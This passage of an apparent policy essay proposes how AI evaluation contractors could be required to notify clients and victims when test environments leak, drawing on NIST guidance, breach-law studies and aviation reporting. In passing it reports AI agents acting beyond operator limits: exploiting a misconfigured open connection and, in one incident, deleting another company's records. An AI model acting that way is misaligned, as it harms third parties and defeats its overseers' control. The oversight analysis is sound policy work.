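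Governments have moved faster. In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is addressed to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents and so covers contractors. The guidance is voluntary, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described it as the federal government's most detailed on securing test environments.

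Three of the ten practices in the guidance are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Their examples include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which fits Irregular's open connection. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable risk of doing so. This would include a test that ran over an open connection the model did not use, which is what happened to exposed clients.

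Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the NIST guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Because the guidance is voluntary, victims cannot enforce it.

Australia followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers incident planning. Its key actions include limiting agents' permissions and rehearsing emergency shutdowns, but not warning other clients. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as future work. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) It also lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but not those of evaluators, even though the October guidance covers evaluators.

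Testing laboratories in other industries already have a more useful standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which accreditation bodies use to assess them. It requires a procedure for work that departs from what was agreed with the customer, including tests run under the wrong environmental conditions. The laboratory must assess the effect on earlier results and, "where necessary", notify the customer. A test that was supposed to be sealed but was online fits this description, and a review of earlier results would help the contractor identify its exposed clients. However, the standard does not cover third parties whose websites a test attacks, and "where necessary" gives a reluctant contractor some room to avoid notifying clients.

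### How much breach laws have helped

Supporters of a statute tend to assume that compulsory notice reduces harm. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti tested this for US breach-notification laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). States adopted these laws at different times, so they could compare the change in identity theft after a state adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet adopted one. They measured identity theft using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

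"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws probably reduced identity theft overall by around 2%.

Even that estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, because a letter about a breach may prompt someone to check their accounts and report a fraud they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit. The comparison between states would also hide some of it if companies wrote to customers in every state once a few states required it, since people in states without a law would have benefited too.

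Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari studied the same question in *More Than a Suspect* (2020), using US data from 2005 to 2017 and a different statistical method. They also found that notification laws slightly reduced identity theft.

These results are only a rough guide to what a law on evaluation contractors would do. A consumer who receives a breach letter can change a password and watch for fraud, but can't recover the stolen data. An AI developer could benefit much more from each notice, because it can search its transcripts, repeat a faulty test and delay a release. But nobody has measured that benefit, and the evidence from breach laws does not prove that compulsory notice works well.

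### What aviation gained by not punishing

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

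1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of an unsafe event.
2. NASA removes the identifying details, and warns whoever can fix an urgent hazard.
3. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had not found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

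The system has received more than two million reports. People will evidently report their own mistakes under these terms, but the total does not measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

Denmark provides a better test of whether protection changes behaviour. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory in aviation, kept the reports confidential and protected people from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), wrote that controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year. Protection and compulsion arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the increase suggests that a legal duty to report does not inevitably lead people to hide their mistakes.

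A reporting scheme for evaluation contractors could copy the protection that aviation gives people who file reports, but not the anonymity, because an exposed client has to know which contractor's environment was faulty and which of its own runs were in it. Contractors might also respond differently to the protection, since they are companies with lawyers and revenue to defend, while aviation reporting protects individuals.

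Aviation also makes reporting mandatory for its most serious events. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The confidential system operates alongside this requirement and mostly receives reports of near misses.

### A short law with detailed contracts

The most promising arrangement for evaluation contractors combines law, contract and voluntary practice. A short, general statute would require contractors to notify exposed clients and identifiable victims promptly. Contracts would name the contacts and define the boundary of each test. Professional standards would cover the technical checks, which change fastest.

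Developers could put the duty into their contracts now, without waiting for the statute, and lawmakers could later extend it to contractors whose clients had not asked for it. If those contracts worked well for several years and victims reliably heard about break-ins, the case for a statute would be much weaker. But in August Irregular refused to tell Martin whether more clients were affected, which suggests that outsiders could check very little for themselves in the meantime.

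### Would contractors stop looking for faults?

A contractor that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less carefully. Requiring regular searches helps, but a contractor can do those badly, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a search found nothing because it was poor or because there was nothing to find. A regulator could also draw on the aviation rules and reward honesty. It could waive or sharply reduce its penalty for an inadvertent fault if the contractor notified its clients within 24 hours of confirming the fault, but only once in a set number of years.

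The waiver would let some careless contractors off lightly. A firm that skipped a basic check could avoid a fine by reporting promptly, which may seem unjust to the company whose records a model deleted. The waiver should therefore cover only the regulator's penalty and leave the victim free to sue. This limit makes the waiver less attractive to contractors, who may fear a lawsuit more than a fine.

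### Would small evaluators survive?

Sending a notice is cheap, but storing months of logs, monitoring tests live and buying insurance are expensive, and a small research group might give up dangerous tests as a result. Johnson reports that critics already accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of relying too heavily on a few little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Those critics would prefer more established security firms, so they might not mind losing some small groups, but developers would then have fewer independent testers with specialist knowledge of AI.

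It would be better to scale duties to the danger of the test than to exempt small firms, because a staff threshold like the one in NIS2 might have excluded Irregular itself. Every contractor would send the first notice, but only those testing highly capable models with safeguards off would need live monitoring and outside audits. Desai similarly wants expectations to match the risks, so that smaller developers can afford to take part.

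Someone then has to decide which tests are dangerous, and both the contractor and the client save money by choosing the lower-risk category. A small firm that specialises in the most dangerous tests would get no relief. Its clients could pay for the extra precautions, but that would make evaluations more expensive, and some developers might order fewer.

### Would clients drown in alerts?

The usual way to avoid trivial alerts is to set a severity threshold. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, but they leave a common scale to future work. Until one exists, each contractor would score its own failures, as SolarWinds did when its staff gave both early warnings a 0 on the company's scale.

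The severity of a fault should therefore affect how the contractor notifies a client, but should affect how soon only in trivial cases. If a model acted on someone else's system, the contractor would telephone the client. If the connection was only open during the client's runs, the contractor would send a written notice within a day. If the only outside traffic went to a harmless address, such as the contractor's own update server, a monthly summary would be enough.

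The number of urgent notices would probably be manageable. If a contractor found 50 wrong settings a year, and a tenth of them had opened a way out while tests were running, even a client exposed to every one would get only five notices a year. The risk with the monthly summary is that a contractor could wrongly judge some traffic harmless and leave its client uninformed for weeks.

### Penalties, damages and loss of accreditation

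Any of these duties needs a consequence for contractors that ignore it.

| Means of enforcement | Who can use it | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A regulator | Deliberate concealment, including from victims | The regulator has to find out, and a large fine could close a small firm |
| Contract damages | A client | Late or incomplete notice to that client | The client's loss is hard to prove, and victims usually can't claim |
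| Loss of accreditation | An accrediting body | Poor records and repeated failures | Developers may have few other contractors to turn to |

The less likely a hidden fault is to be discovered, the larger the fine needed to deter concealment. Suppose notifying clients costs a contractor *C* in lost business and legal claims, and the fine for concealment is *F*. If the contractor hides the fault and someone discovers it, with probability *q*, the contractor loses both *C* and *F*. Hiding therefore costs *q*(*C* + *F*) on average, which exceeds *C* only if *F* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

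| Chance that a hidden fault comes out | Fine needed to make hiding more costly |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 4 × *C* |
| 50% | More than *C* |
| 80% | More than *C*/4 |

If notifying would cost a contractor $2 million and the chance of discovery were 20%, the fine would have to exceed $8 million. A fine capped at $1 million, as in California's SB 53, would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above two in three. Real contractors also care about their reputations and consciences, so they are less calculating than the formula assumes. Still, it suggests that log audits, which raise *q*, and protection for prompt reports, which lowers *C*, could achieve more than large fines that a small firm could not pay.

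Damages are better suited to ordinary lateness. A client could claim the cost of repeating a spoiled test, but would find it hard to prove how much money it had lost through a three-day delay. The contract could instead set a sum for each day of delay, as long as the sum was not so large that a court would refuse to enforce it as a penalty. A big developer might not bother to claim, especially if it relied on the contractor for its next release. Irregular's founder said that the company had lost no clients after the incidents, so clients may not punish a contractor, even their own.

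An accrediting body could inspect a contractor's records before anything went wrong, which neither a court nor a client's lawyer normally does. In a market with few firms, withdrawing accreditation would be so disruptive that contractors might not believe the threat. The body could instead suspend a contractor only from tests run with safeguards off, until the contractor showed that it could trace and notify every exposed client. The body would also need funding that did not depend too heavily on the firms it inspected.
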